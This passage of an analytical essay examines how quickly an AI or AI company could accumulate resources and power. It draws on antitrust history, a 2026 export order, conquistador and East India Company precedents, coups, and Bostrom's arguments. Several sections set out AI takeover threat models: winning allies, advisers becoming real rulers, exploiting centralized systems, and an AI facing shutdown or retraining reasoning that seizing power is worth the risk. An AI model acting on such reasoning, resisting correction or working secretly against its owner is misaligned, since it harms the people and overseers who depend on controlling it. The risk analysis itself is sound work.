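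Getting a permit depends partly on persuading people. An AI could prepare complete applications, find sites where few people would object and offer residents lower electricity bills. It couldn't make an election come sooner, and opponents could use AI as well.

The quickest way to get more computing without waiting for construction is to take over machines that already exist. A company with a very profitable use for computing could outbid others for it, much as Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity, but this wouldn't add to the total supply. A company that began with 5% of the world's AI computing could double its share only a little more than four times before it had all the machines, and owners would charge more as fewer remained. After that, it would need more efficient software or have to wait for new chips and power plants.

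## Laws and government intervention

A town council can delay a data center, but a national government can split up a company, block its share sale or order it to switch off a product. How much this limits growth depends on how long the government takes to act, which has ranged from three days to three decades. A company growing at Anthropic's record pace, doubling every 3.3 months, would grow about 2% in three days and about 54-fold in 19 months.

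### Standard Oil's rise

In 1862 John D. Rockefeller, a young merchant in Cleveland, and his partner put $4,000 into an oil refinery. In June 1870 he combined his refineries into the Standard Oil Company, with capital of $1 million. This was equivalent to doubling the original investment every year, although some of the money came from new partners. Tarbell (1904), in *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, credits him with unusual skill at bargaining, borrowing and avoiding waste. Standard was the largest refiner in Cleveland, but its 1,500 barrels a day were about 3% of the country's capacity.

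Standard Oil's rivals suspected that its real edge was cheaper transport. Railroads competing for oil shipments quietly gave favored customers rebates, which were refunds of part of the published rate. The rebates generally went to whoever shipped the most. Standard's advantage could therefore compound, since cheaper freight could bring it more business, which strengthened its claim to a rebate.

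In January 1872 Rockefeller and a few other refiners, calling themselves the South Improvement Company, signed secret contracts with the main railroads. Under these contracts, an outsider in Cleveland would pay 80 cents to bring in a barrel of crude oil, while a member would pay 40 cents. The railroad would also give the company 40 cents of what the outsider paid, so it would profit from every barrel its rivals shipped.

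Rockefeller then visited Cleveland's other refiners one by one and offered them cash or Standard shares for their plants. Robert Hanna's firm, which earned about 30% a year on a plant that had cost $75,000, refused at first. The railroad told Hanna that he could have Standard's rate only if he shipped as much oil, and the firm sold for $45,000. Within three months at least 21 of the city's 26 refineries had sold out, and Standard's capacity had risen to 10,000 barrels a day, over a fifth of the national total. Its capacity had doubled about every five weeks, faster than any company's revenue in the earlier sections, though Standard bought this capacity instead of building it.

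Tarbell wasn't neutral, because the scheme had threatened her father's oil business, but she relied heavily on sworn testimony. The government later alleged an even larger takeover, of all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries, according to the US Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U S* (1911).

The scheme became public in late February, when railroad clerks put the new rates into effect by mistake. Oil producers refused to sell to the group, and the railroads canceled the contracts. Within about two months, according to Financial History (2012), Pennsylvania had revoked the South Improvement Company's charter. Standard still kept the refineries it had already bought.

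By about 1880, Standard Oil had roughly 90% of American refining. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that it managed a cartel for the railroads, moving its shipments between them so that each kept its agreed share of the traffic. In return, the railroads helped it buy its competitors. The government alleged that Standard also controlled 90% of oil production, but that can't be right, since the Supreme Court noted that it controlled very little crude oil. The Court thought that control of refining gave Standard power over crude anyway.

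### Thirty-one years to a breakup

Officials knew about Standard Oil almost from the start. Congressional committees examined it in 1872 and 1876, and Pennsylvania's examiners in 1879, according to Tarbell's *The History of the Standard Oil Company*. But the United States had no federal law against monopolies until the Sherman Act of 1890.

Ohio's supreme court declared the Standard Oil trust void in March 1892. According to the federal government, the trust controlled 84 companies at the time and merely moved its shares in 64 of them to the other 20, which the same people owned. In 1899 the group put everything under Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose home state allowed one corporation to own others.

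The federal government sued Standard Oil on November 15, 1906. An examiner spent 21 months on the evidence, and the record grew to about 12,000 pages. A lower court ordered a breakup in 1909, Standard appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the arguments twice before upholding the order on May 15, 1911.

Standard had dominated refining for about 31 years by then. For the first ten, there was no federal law against monopoly. For the next 16, the government had the Sherman Act but didn't sue Standard under it, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 1895, in a case about sugar refiners, that the act didn't cover manufacturing. The lawsuit then took four and a half years.

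The breakup may also have mattered less than its fame suggests. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, points out that competitors had been eroding Standard's share since 1899, and historians commonly put its share of refining at around 64% by 1911. Frank Kellogg, the government's lawyer, claimed 85% or more in *Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*, but he was trying to win a case. The ruling also didn't make Rockefeller poorer, because shareholders received stock in each successor company and the stock soon rose in price.

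### Google and Uber

By 2009 Google handled about 80% of American internet searches. The Federal Trade Commission investigated its search practices and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data with competitors. But he let Google keep its browser, Chrome, and continue paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with it while the case went on.

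The government and Google both appealed. The government wants to end the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), and Google wants the court to overturn the verdict. Both asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In a separate case about advertising technology, another judge found that Google had broken the law but declined in September 2026 to break up the company. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), whose institute filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies were far too weak for the offenses. American enforcers have now tried and failed three times to break up a large technology company, according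 to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

Uber, like Binance before its guilty plea, grew before resolving its legal problems. It began offering rides in San Francisco in mid-2010, and that October city and state regulators ordered it to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In September 2013 California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies. Investors valued Uber at about $3.5 billion around that time and at about $41 billion in December 2014, a doubling every four and a half months.

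Inspectors couldn't easily shut Uber down because the cars belonged to thousands of drivers. Uber also used a program called Greyball to keep its cars away from officials it had identified. When New York's mayor proposed a limit on its growth in 2015, Uber campaigned against the plan with help from its customers, and the city backed down. The city passed a limit in August 2018, when New York had more than 100,000 cars for hire, up from about 63,000 in 2015. The limit stopped most new licenses but left existing cars on the road.

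France was more effective. Uber launched a service there with unlicensed drivers in early 2014 and kept it going despite a new law. In June 2015 French police detained two Uber executives, and Uber suspended the service within a week.

### Interventions that took days

Ant Group, a Chinese payments and lending company that Jack Ma controlled, was due to start trading on November 5, 2020. Its $35 billion share sale would have been the largest ever. In late October, Ma had publicly criticized China's financial regulators. On November 2, the central bank and three other regulators summoned him, and the next day the Shanghai exchange halted the listing (Fortune, 2020). Hong Kong's exchange did the same.

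The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives two reasons why Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing: regulators had summoned its leaders, and the regulatory environment had changed. Regulators had caused both themselves and didn't have to prove that Ant had done anything wrong.

The American government acted almost as abruptly in June 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, on June 9 (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. A script that tested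 Fable about once a minute lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived, according to the log published in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order came as a private letter from the Commerce Department, which regularly uses such letters to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely generally wasn't an export. No other agency reviewed the order, and a senior Commerce official told Congress that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

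A customer sued, but the department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The suspension had little visible effect on Anthropic's revenue. Most of the two weeks fell in the quarter when the company grew fastest that year. The two models were only days old when the suspension began, and the older ones stayed on sale.

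The order may have been a mistake. Anthropic said the government had evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't check its claim because the government didn't publish the evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labeled it a supply chain risk in February.

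### What decides the delay

The table separates the time before anyone took formal action from the time that action took to produce a result. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | Starting point | First formal action | Result | Time before action | Time from action to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Improvement Company | Contracts, January 1872 | State revokes charter, spring 1872 | Company ends | About 3 months | Immediate |
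| Standard Oil | 90% of refining, about 1880 | Federal suit, November 1906 | Breakup upheld, May 1911 | About 26 years | 4.5 years |
| Napster | Launch, June 1999 | Record companies sue, December 1999 | Shutdown, July 2001 | 6 months | 19 months |
| LimeWire | Launch, 2000 | Record companies sue, August 2006 | Shutdown, October 2010 | About 6 years | 4 years |
| Google search | 80% of searches, 2009 | Federal suit, October 2020 | Limited remedies, September 2025, under appeal | About 11 years | Nearly 5 years |
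| Uber in California | Launch, mid-2010 | Order to stop, October 2010 | Legalized, September 2013 | About 4 months | Nearly 3 years |
| Uber in New York | Launch, 2011 | Limit proposed, 2015 | Limit passed, August 2018 | About 4 years | 3 years |
| Ant Group | Consumer lending, about 2015 | Summons, November 2, 2020 | Share sale halted, November 3 | About 5 years | 1 day |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Launch, June 9, 2026 | Order, June 12 | Models disabled, June 12 | 3 days | Under 5 hours |

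Courts take years because they need proof and allow appeals, and a company can usually keep operating in the meantime. Under an executive order, the company has to stop first and argue afterwards. Officials can issue such an order within days if they have the legal power, a known target and a single place where they can stop the whole activity. For Ant, that place was the stock exchange, and for Anthropic it was the servers that ran its models.

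The cases against Napster and LimeWire, two music-sharing programs, show that courts can more easily stop a service that has a central point of control. The plaintiffs and the law were much the same in both cases. Napster kept a central index of songs, so a court could order the company to block them before the case ended. LimeWire's users found one another's files directly. Its case took more than twice as long, and some old copies of the program still worked after the company shut down.

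AI models can spread in the same way if their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings also leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

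Even when governments have a means of intervening, a target and a chokepoint, officials must also want to act. New York could have limited Uber's cars in 2015, and China could have restrained Ant's lending years before the share sale. In the Standard Oil, Google and Ant cases, most of the delay came before any formal action, so faster courts would have shortened it only a little.

The American government has since tried to act earlier with AI. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and in early August it reportedly finalized a voluntary framework for the strongest models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If officials examine each model before its release, they could act before it earns anything. But the framework was still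 secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

### The legal status of an AI

An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own property, sue anybody or sign a contract in its own name. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no human looked at it. Those users are also responsible for the software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. American appeals courts have ruled that an AI can't be a patent's inventor or a copyrighted work's author. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

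If an AI follows the law, a person or company holds its money, and a government can sue that holder, refuse it a license or shut it down. Officials can therefore act quickly against the AI by acting against the holder.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how a program might control a company that can own property and sign contracts. Somebody sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever the program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that criminals could use such companies, and that states competing for registration fees would be slow to ban them. The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would accept Bayern's reading of the law, and many states dissolve a company that has no members. Banks also have to identify a person who controls the company, so the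 AI would probably need a human to pose as that person.

Scholars disagree about whether the law should give AIs rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They reason that an AI with no rights has little to lose by fighting humans, and that being able to profit from trade would give it a reason to keep the peace. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood would let people avoid liability for harm by shifting it to an AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving AIs legal duties without necessarily giving them rights, and designing them to refuse illegal orders.

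Property rights would let an AI compound its wealth without a human holder, but they would also give courts known assets to freeze. A small change in what a legal person may do can matter a great deal. New Jersey's decision to let corporations own other corporations helped Standard Oil escape Ohio's ruling.

### An AI with a lawful owner

An AI's lack of legal rights may matter little in practice, because the firm or government that uses it already has legal standing. A company with a far better AI than its rivals could buy data centers, sign contracts, hire lobbyists and challenge regulators in court, all in its own name. This seems right for an AI that works with its owner's approval, and the relevant precedents are then Standard Oil, Uber and Google, which all had years to grow.

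Such a company would still be easier to stop than Uber was, as long as it ran its AI in a few large data centers. Anthropic switched off its best models within hours because it chose to obey, and the government knew what to ask for because Anthropic had just announced the models. A company that kept its strongest AI for internal use would give officials less warning. An AI secretly working against its owner would also give them less warning, and the owner might not know what to report.

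AI could also speed up the courts. Even if it had cut evidence-gathering in the Standard Oil case from 21 months to one, the case would still have taken 34 months, because judges have to hold hearings and consider appeals. A company that doubled every 3.3 months could in theory grow more than a thousandfold in that time. Judges could order the company to stop expanding while the case continued, but they would first need some evidence of harm, and the company could use AI to dispute that evidence.

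A government that used the AI itself would be harder to restrain by law. The officials who could order a halt within hours would be the ones benefiting from it, and anyone who objected would have to go to court.

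## From resources to rule over others

Money can buy computers and pay employees, but most people don't have to obey whoever has it. The fastest gains in power on record came from taking over existing organizations. A state has tax collectors, soldiers, judges and millions of people who are used to following orders. Someone who takes over its leadership gets all of these at once, without the years of hiring and building that limit a growing firm.

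In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued against the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Christiano relied on a similar idea when he compared an AI team with the world's militaries. Kokotajlo pointed to three conquests of the early 1500s, in which small forces with a modest lead in technology and diplomacy won vast territories within a few years.

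### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and by Kokotajlo's figures more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some of the cities on his way inland and allied with others that resented Aztec rule. He reached the capital in November, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him.

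In May 1520 Cortés had to leave for the coast because the governor of Cuba had sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled that summer with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés came back with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, and the city fell in August.

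The army on Cortés's side grew at least 160-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months. He hadn't trained or paid most of these soldiers, who came with their own commanders and reasons for fighting. Anthropic's revenue has grown at almost the same pace as this army.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. On November 16 the Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa in the town of Cajamarca, massacred his guards and captured him, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*. Pizarro ruled through his captive for months and then killed him. He took the Inca capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies in November 1533 and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca.

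Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped his king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand men, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, failed to take Aden in 1513, and got firm control of Hormuz only in 1515. Without Aden, Portugal couldn't close the rival trade route through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513 is therefore too generous.

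| Commander | Europeans at the start | Main gains | Time taken | What became of him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 | Tenochtitlan and much of central Mexico | 28 months | Lost the government of Mexico by 1526 |
| Pizarro | 168 | Cuzco and a puppet emperor | About a year from the ambush | Spanish rivals killed him in 1541 |
| Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Goa, Malacca and Hormuz | About 5 years | Lost his post in 1515 and died that year |

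None of the three founded a state of his own. Cortés became governor of Mexico in 1522, but others had taken over the government by the time he returned from a campaign in Honduras, and in 1528 Charles V refused to make him viceroy (*The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*). The Spanish crown gained the territory even though it had not planned his expedition.

### Technology and experience

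Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary but not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guesses that they would have lacked the skill at strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had gained from almost three decades of subduing the Caribbean islands.

He then wrote down predictions about both conquests, read a long history of them, and scored his predictions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa let the Spaniards past his forts and came to meet them with unarmed attendants, and his subjects kept obeying him after his capture. Someone who had heard about Moctezuma might have avoided all three mistakes. The Aztecs learned quickly during the war, but only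 by losing battles, and they never made good use of pikes against cavalry.

Historians disagree about how much technology mattered. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), makes it the main explanation and counts ships, navigation, horses and printing as well as weapons. She also rejects the popular story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. One of the first writers to print that claim, in 1552, had never been to the Americas, and Cortés never made it in his letters. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects explanations based on European superiority, including superior technology. Steel armor seems to have mattered less than people assume, since many Spaniards swapped it for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

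If experience was the decisive advantage, the precedent is harder to apply to AI, because no AI has practice at taking over countries. An AI could study every recorded case, but so could the people trying to stop it, and unlike Atahualpa, they would know that such an attack was possible.

### Smallpox

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument often reply that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, apparently with the force that came to arrest Cortés, and it killed Moctezuma's successor within months. It reached Peru before Pizarro did and probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, whose deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

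Kokotajlo points out that Cortés had already captured Moctezuma before the smallpox epidemic began, that the disease killed his allies too, and that Albuquerque won without help from it. He put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. This was one person's judgment, based on William Prescott's history from the 1840s. Jason Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reviews eight recent books that try to move away from Prescott's focus on a few brave and clever Spaniards.

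Comparing numbers doesn't settle the dispute. An empire of several million people that lost nine-tenths of them would still outnumber 500 Spaniards by hundreds to one, but it might no longer have working armies or agreed leaders. Kokotajlo suspects that disease helped mainly by causing chaos, which the Spaniards then exploited. According to Eakin (2018), Restall treats disease as one cause among several and puts more weight on Moctezuma's decision to let Cortés into the city. Mexico looks like the better precedent, because in Peru it is hard to separate what Pizarro achieved from what the epidemic had already done.

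### The allies

Historians today mostly object to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies were roughly similar in size. Dyck calls it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. Stefan Rinke, in one of the books Dyck reviews, treats the city's fall as the end of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples.

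The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Carballo (2021) writes in *Native conquistadors* that its people fought Cortés when he arrived and then joined him, supplying tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, a safe base and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought. He argues that the conquest would have been impossible without indigenous allies.

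Kokotajlo largely accepts this and builds it into his argument in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings in allies for the next battle.

A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose ten cities resent an empire. One will rebel alone, another will join once one has rebelled, another once two have, and so on up to nine. The first rebellion then sets off the other nine. But if the city that needed one partner needs two instead, the rebellion stops at the first city. An outsider strong enough to count as the second partner would bring in all the rest. The outsider's effect depends much more on how close the cities already were to rebelling than on the size of its army.

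This explains how Cortés could help bring down the empire, but not why the Spaniards ended up ruling allies who outnumbered them by about a hundred to one. Carballo argues that the two sides understood the alliance differently. In Mesoamerica a victorious city usually collected taxes and left local politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain was starting to impose. The Tlaxcalans did negotiate some autonomy, which lasted for the rest of the century. Other allies did worse, and the Spaniards broke treaties they had signed.

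An AI could find allies in the same way, by offering one country or party help against its rivals. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side. He thinks this could happen even if AI progress is gradual and many other AIs are under control. The danger seems real, because people losing a conflict have often accepted help from a partner they didn't understand. But an AI's allies would have read warnings about it, while the Tlaxcalans knew little about Spain.

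### Help from home, and expeditions that failed

Spain and Portugal sent only a tiny part of their strength on these conquests, so Kokotajlo describes them as small groups defeating states. That description fits the fighting, but the groups still depended on a larger power. Cortés lost hundreds of men in 1520, but ships kept bringing more, and a year later he had twice his original number. He also told Moctezuma that he was an ambassador from Charles V, which helped him get an audience. When Manco Inca rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco, 196 Spaniards and some 500 native allies held out there, according to HistoryNet. He destroyed four columns of reinforcements but still couldn't retake the city. A conqueror with no home country would have found it much harder to replace such losses.

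A list of successful conquests also leaves out the failures. When somebody raised this after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. He argued that this didn't matter much, because the Americas had only two great empires and both fell. But two successes in two attempts are weak evidence. Even if each attempt had only a 22% chance of success, both would succeed about one time in 20. The attempts also weren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

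Several of the failures were not cases of wandering about and starving:

- Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, set out in 1534 to take the northern Inca lands with about 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans. Many of them died crossing the snowbound Andes, and he arrived to find Pizarro's partner already there. He sold most of his force and went home.
- In Florida, Timucua people destroyed a Spanish mission in 1549, a hurricane wrecked a large colonizing expedition ten years later, and three more attempts failed between 1560 and 1563, according to *The Western Invasion*. Philip II then stopped all efforts to settle there.
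- Albuquerque took part in a failed attack on Calicut in 1510, the same year he captured Goa, lost it and captured it again.

Florida had no emperor to capture and no capital whose fall would end the war. The Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala, who lived in many small states, also held out much longer than the Aztecs. Their last independent kingdom fell in 1697. The Spaniards did best where they could capture an existing central government. By the same reasoning, a modern country that runs its army, payments and communications through a few connected systems would be easier to take over than one that doesn't.

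### How long control took

Even in the empires, control spread slowly. One of Restall's seven myths of the conquest is that the Spaniards completed it quickly. In Mexico they left many local rulers and tax systems in place for years. In Peru, Manco Inca withdrew to the mountains and founded a state that survived until 1572, 40 years after the ambush at Cajamarca. Meanwhile, the Spaniards fought a series of civil wars among themselves.

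Kokotajlo replies that we should measure how long the victims still have a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, rather than how long full control takes. That chance had probably gone by August 1521 in Mexico, but in Peru it lasted until at least 1536, when Manco came close to retaking Cuzco. This standard seems right for judging a danger, since a slow occupation is little comfort to people who can no longer win back their freedom. By this standard, the conquests were much faster than the dates of full control suggest, but the Incas still had about four years to respond.

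### A company that became a government

Private companies have conquered territory too, with mixed results. In 1528 Charles V let the Welsers, a German banking family, govern Venezuela. Their company traded in slaves, searched for gold and held the colony only until 1556. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, eventually did far better. But when it went to war in 1686 with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, the company lost, paid a fine and had to ask for the emperor's pardon.

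By the 1750s the empire had broken into rival states, and the Company was able to take over the richest of them, Bengal. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly a third of them Europeans, against some 50,000 under the nawab, Bengal's ruler. Clive had already made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. Most of the nawab's army did not fight. About 20 of the Company's men were killed. The Company then made Mir Jafar nawab and collected enormous payments from him.

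In 1764 the Company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The next year, eight years after Plassey, he gave the trading company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighboring provinces. They were home to more than 20 million people, and their taxes gave the Company the income of a large state.

The Company could now use taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who won more territory, which yielded more taxes. Its army grew from about 3,000 regular troops in 1750 to between 150,000 and 260,000 in the early 1800s, when it was larger than the armies of most European states. It doubled about every nine years, far more slowly than Cortés's coalition grew. Each new province took time to tax and defend, and at first the wars often cost more than they brought in.

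The Company was also subject to the British government. Heavy military spending and a terrible famine in Bengal left it short of money, and by 1772 it was asking Britain for a loan. In return for the loan, Parliament gave the government some oversight of the Company through the Regulating Act of 1773. An act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took direct control of India.

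The British state began regulating the Company eight years after the tax grant but took 93 years to end its rule. The state always had the means to act, because the Company depended on a British charter, British loans and the Royal Navy. People in Bengal had no representation in Parliament and much less protection than people in Britain. A government could likewise control an AI company at home while the company, or the government itself, used the AI to dominate people elsewhere.

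### How often coups succeed

A coup is the quickest way to take over a state, because the plotters start inside it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled the standard list of coups, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

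"Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010" lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227, about half, succeeded. There were about 140 independent countries on average over the period, so the average country had roughly a 5% chance of a coup attempt in a given year and a 3% chance of a successful one. But coups are concentrated in poorer countries and places that have had one before, and they have become less common since the 1960s.

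Most coups are over within days. In July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to seize power on a Friday evening and failed by the next morning. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained the president, the army's leaders backed it a day later, and the guard's commander soon declared himself head of state. No firm or fortune discussed so far gained so much so quickly, though the commander only took over an existing government, in one of the world's poorest countries.

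The success rate of one half covers only people who thought a coup worth attempting. The data leave out the many who gave up after counting their supporters and those the police caught before they could act. A randomly chosen colonel would do far worse. Holding power for seven days is also a weak test of success, and some plotters who passed it lost power soon afterwards.

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coups in Ghana, argues that coups work much like the rebellion of the ten cities. Most officers care more about avoiding a civil war and ending up on the winning side than about who wins. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio or television station early and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they go along with the coup and it succeeds.

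An army that relied on AI could change these odds. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with AI soldiers and officials would no longer need many people to cooperate. Today a coup can fail because thousands of soldiers refuse to take part. If copies of one AI controlled most of the weapons, their obedience would depend on a single factor, such as whose instructions the AI accepted. An AI acting for itself could exploit the same weakness. Countries could reduce the risk by using several independently built systems and keeping people in command of them, although they would lose some speed.

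### Why leaders with a large lead have stopped short

Some leaders who might have taken much more power didn't try. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the example of the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It could have tried to force other countries to accept its rule, or at least to stay unarmed. Instead it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and when the Soviet Union refused, it let the monopoly lapse.

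Bostrom gives several reasons why people in such a position hold back:

- **Internal disagreement.** Members of a group that seizes power have to worry about one another. If 60 people out of 100 can take everything from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. All 100 may prefer to keep the existing rules.
- **Fear of losing.** A takeover is expensive and its results are hard to predict. Revolutions often end badly for the people who start them.
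- **Limited appetite.** Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because the second million is worth less to them than the first.
- **Moral restraint.** People refuse to do some things even when they expect to gain from them, or simply act as they think a president or general should.

He argues that none of these has to hold for a superintelligent AI. It might have no internal factions, see more clearly whether it would win, value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and have no moral rules. He claims only that people can't rely on an AI having the restraints that humans have, not that every AI would lack them.

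The American example is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the United States probably never had an overwhelming lead, and nobody knows what it would have done with one. In mid-1947 it had only about 13 atomic bombs and had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Eastern Europe. The United States might well have lost a war for world domination, or won one with terrible losses.

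Internal disagreement hasn't reliably restrained people either. Cortés fought the men who came to arrest him, and Pizarro's faction fought his former partner's, but neither dispute saved the Aztec or Inca empire. Bostrom is probably right that copies of one AI would have fewer such conflicts, since they could share the same aims. They might still conflict if each copy cared mainly about its own task or if later training changed some of them. An AI that relied on human allies would face the full unraveling problem, because its allies would have to consider what would happen to them once it no longer needed them.

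A simple calculation shows how fear and appetite work together. Suppose an actor already has a share x of the world's resources and values a share of size y at y^a. If it tries to take everything and fails, it loses what it has. Trying is worthwhile if its chance of success is above

p = x^a

With an a of 1, the actor values ten times the resources ten times as much, so if it has 10% of the world, it should try for the rest whenever its chance of success is above 10%. With an a of 0.1, it is nearly satisfied with that 10% and should try only if its chance is above 79%. If this actor has only 0.1% of the world to lose, the threshold falls to 50%, and if it has nothing to lose, it should try at any chance of success.

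Bostrom's argument focuses on a, but x can matter just as much. Coup plotters accept about even odds, and some of them expect to lose their jobs or their lives if they do nothing. Cortés had disobeyed his governor and risked arrest if he went home without a conquest. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down is in a similar position, even if its ambitions are modest. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights is partly an attempt to raise x. Such rights would do little to restrain an AI whose a is close to 1, because it would still want everything.

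Bostrom's doubts about moral restraint predate today's language models. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers train them to refuse many kinds of harmful requests, so they may well have something like a conscience. That makes the AI without moral limits that he described less likely as a default. But no AI has yet had a real chance to rule a country, and good behavior when little is at stake is weak evidence of how an AI would act if it did. Human morality has also been a poor guide to what people do with a large advantage. Spanish theologians condemned the treatment of the Americas' peoples at the time, with limited effect.

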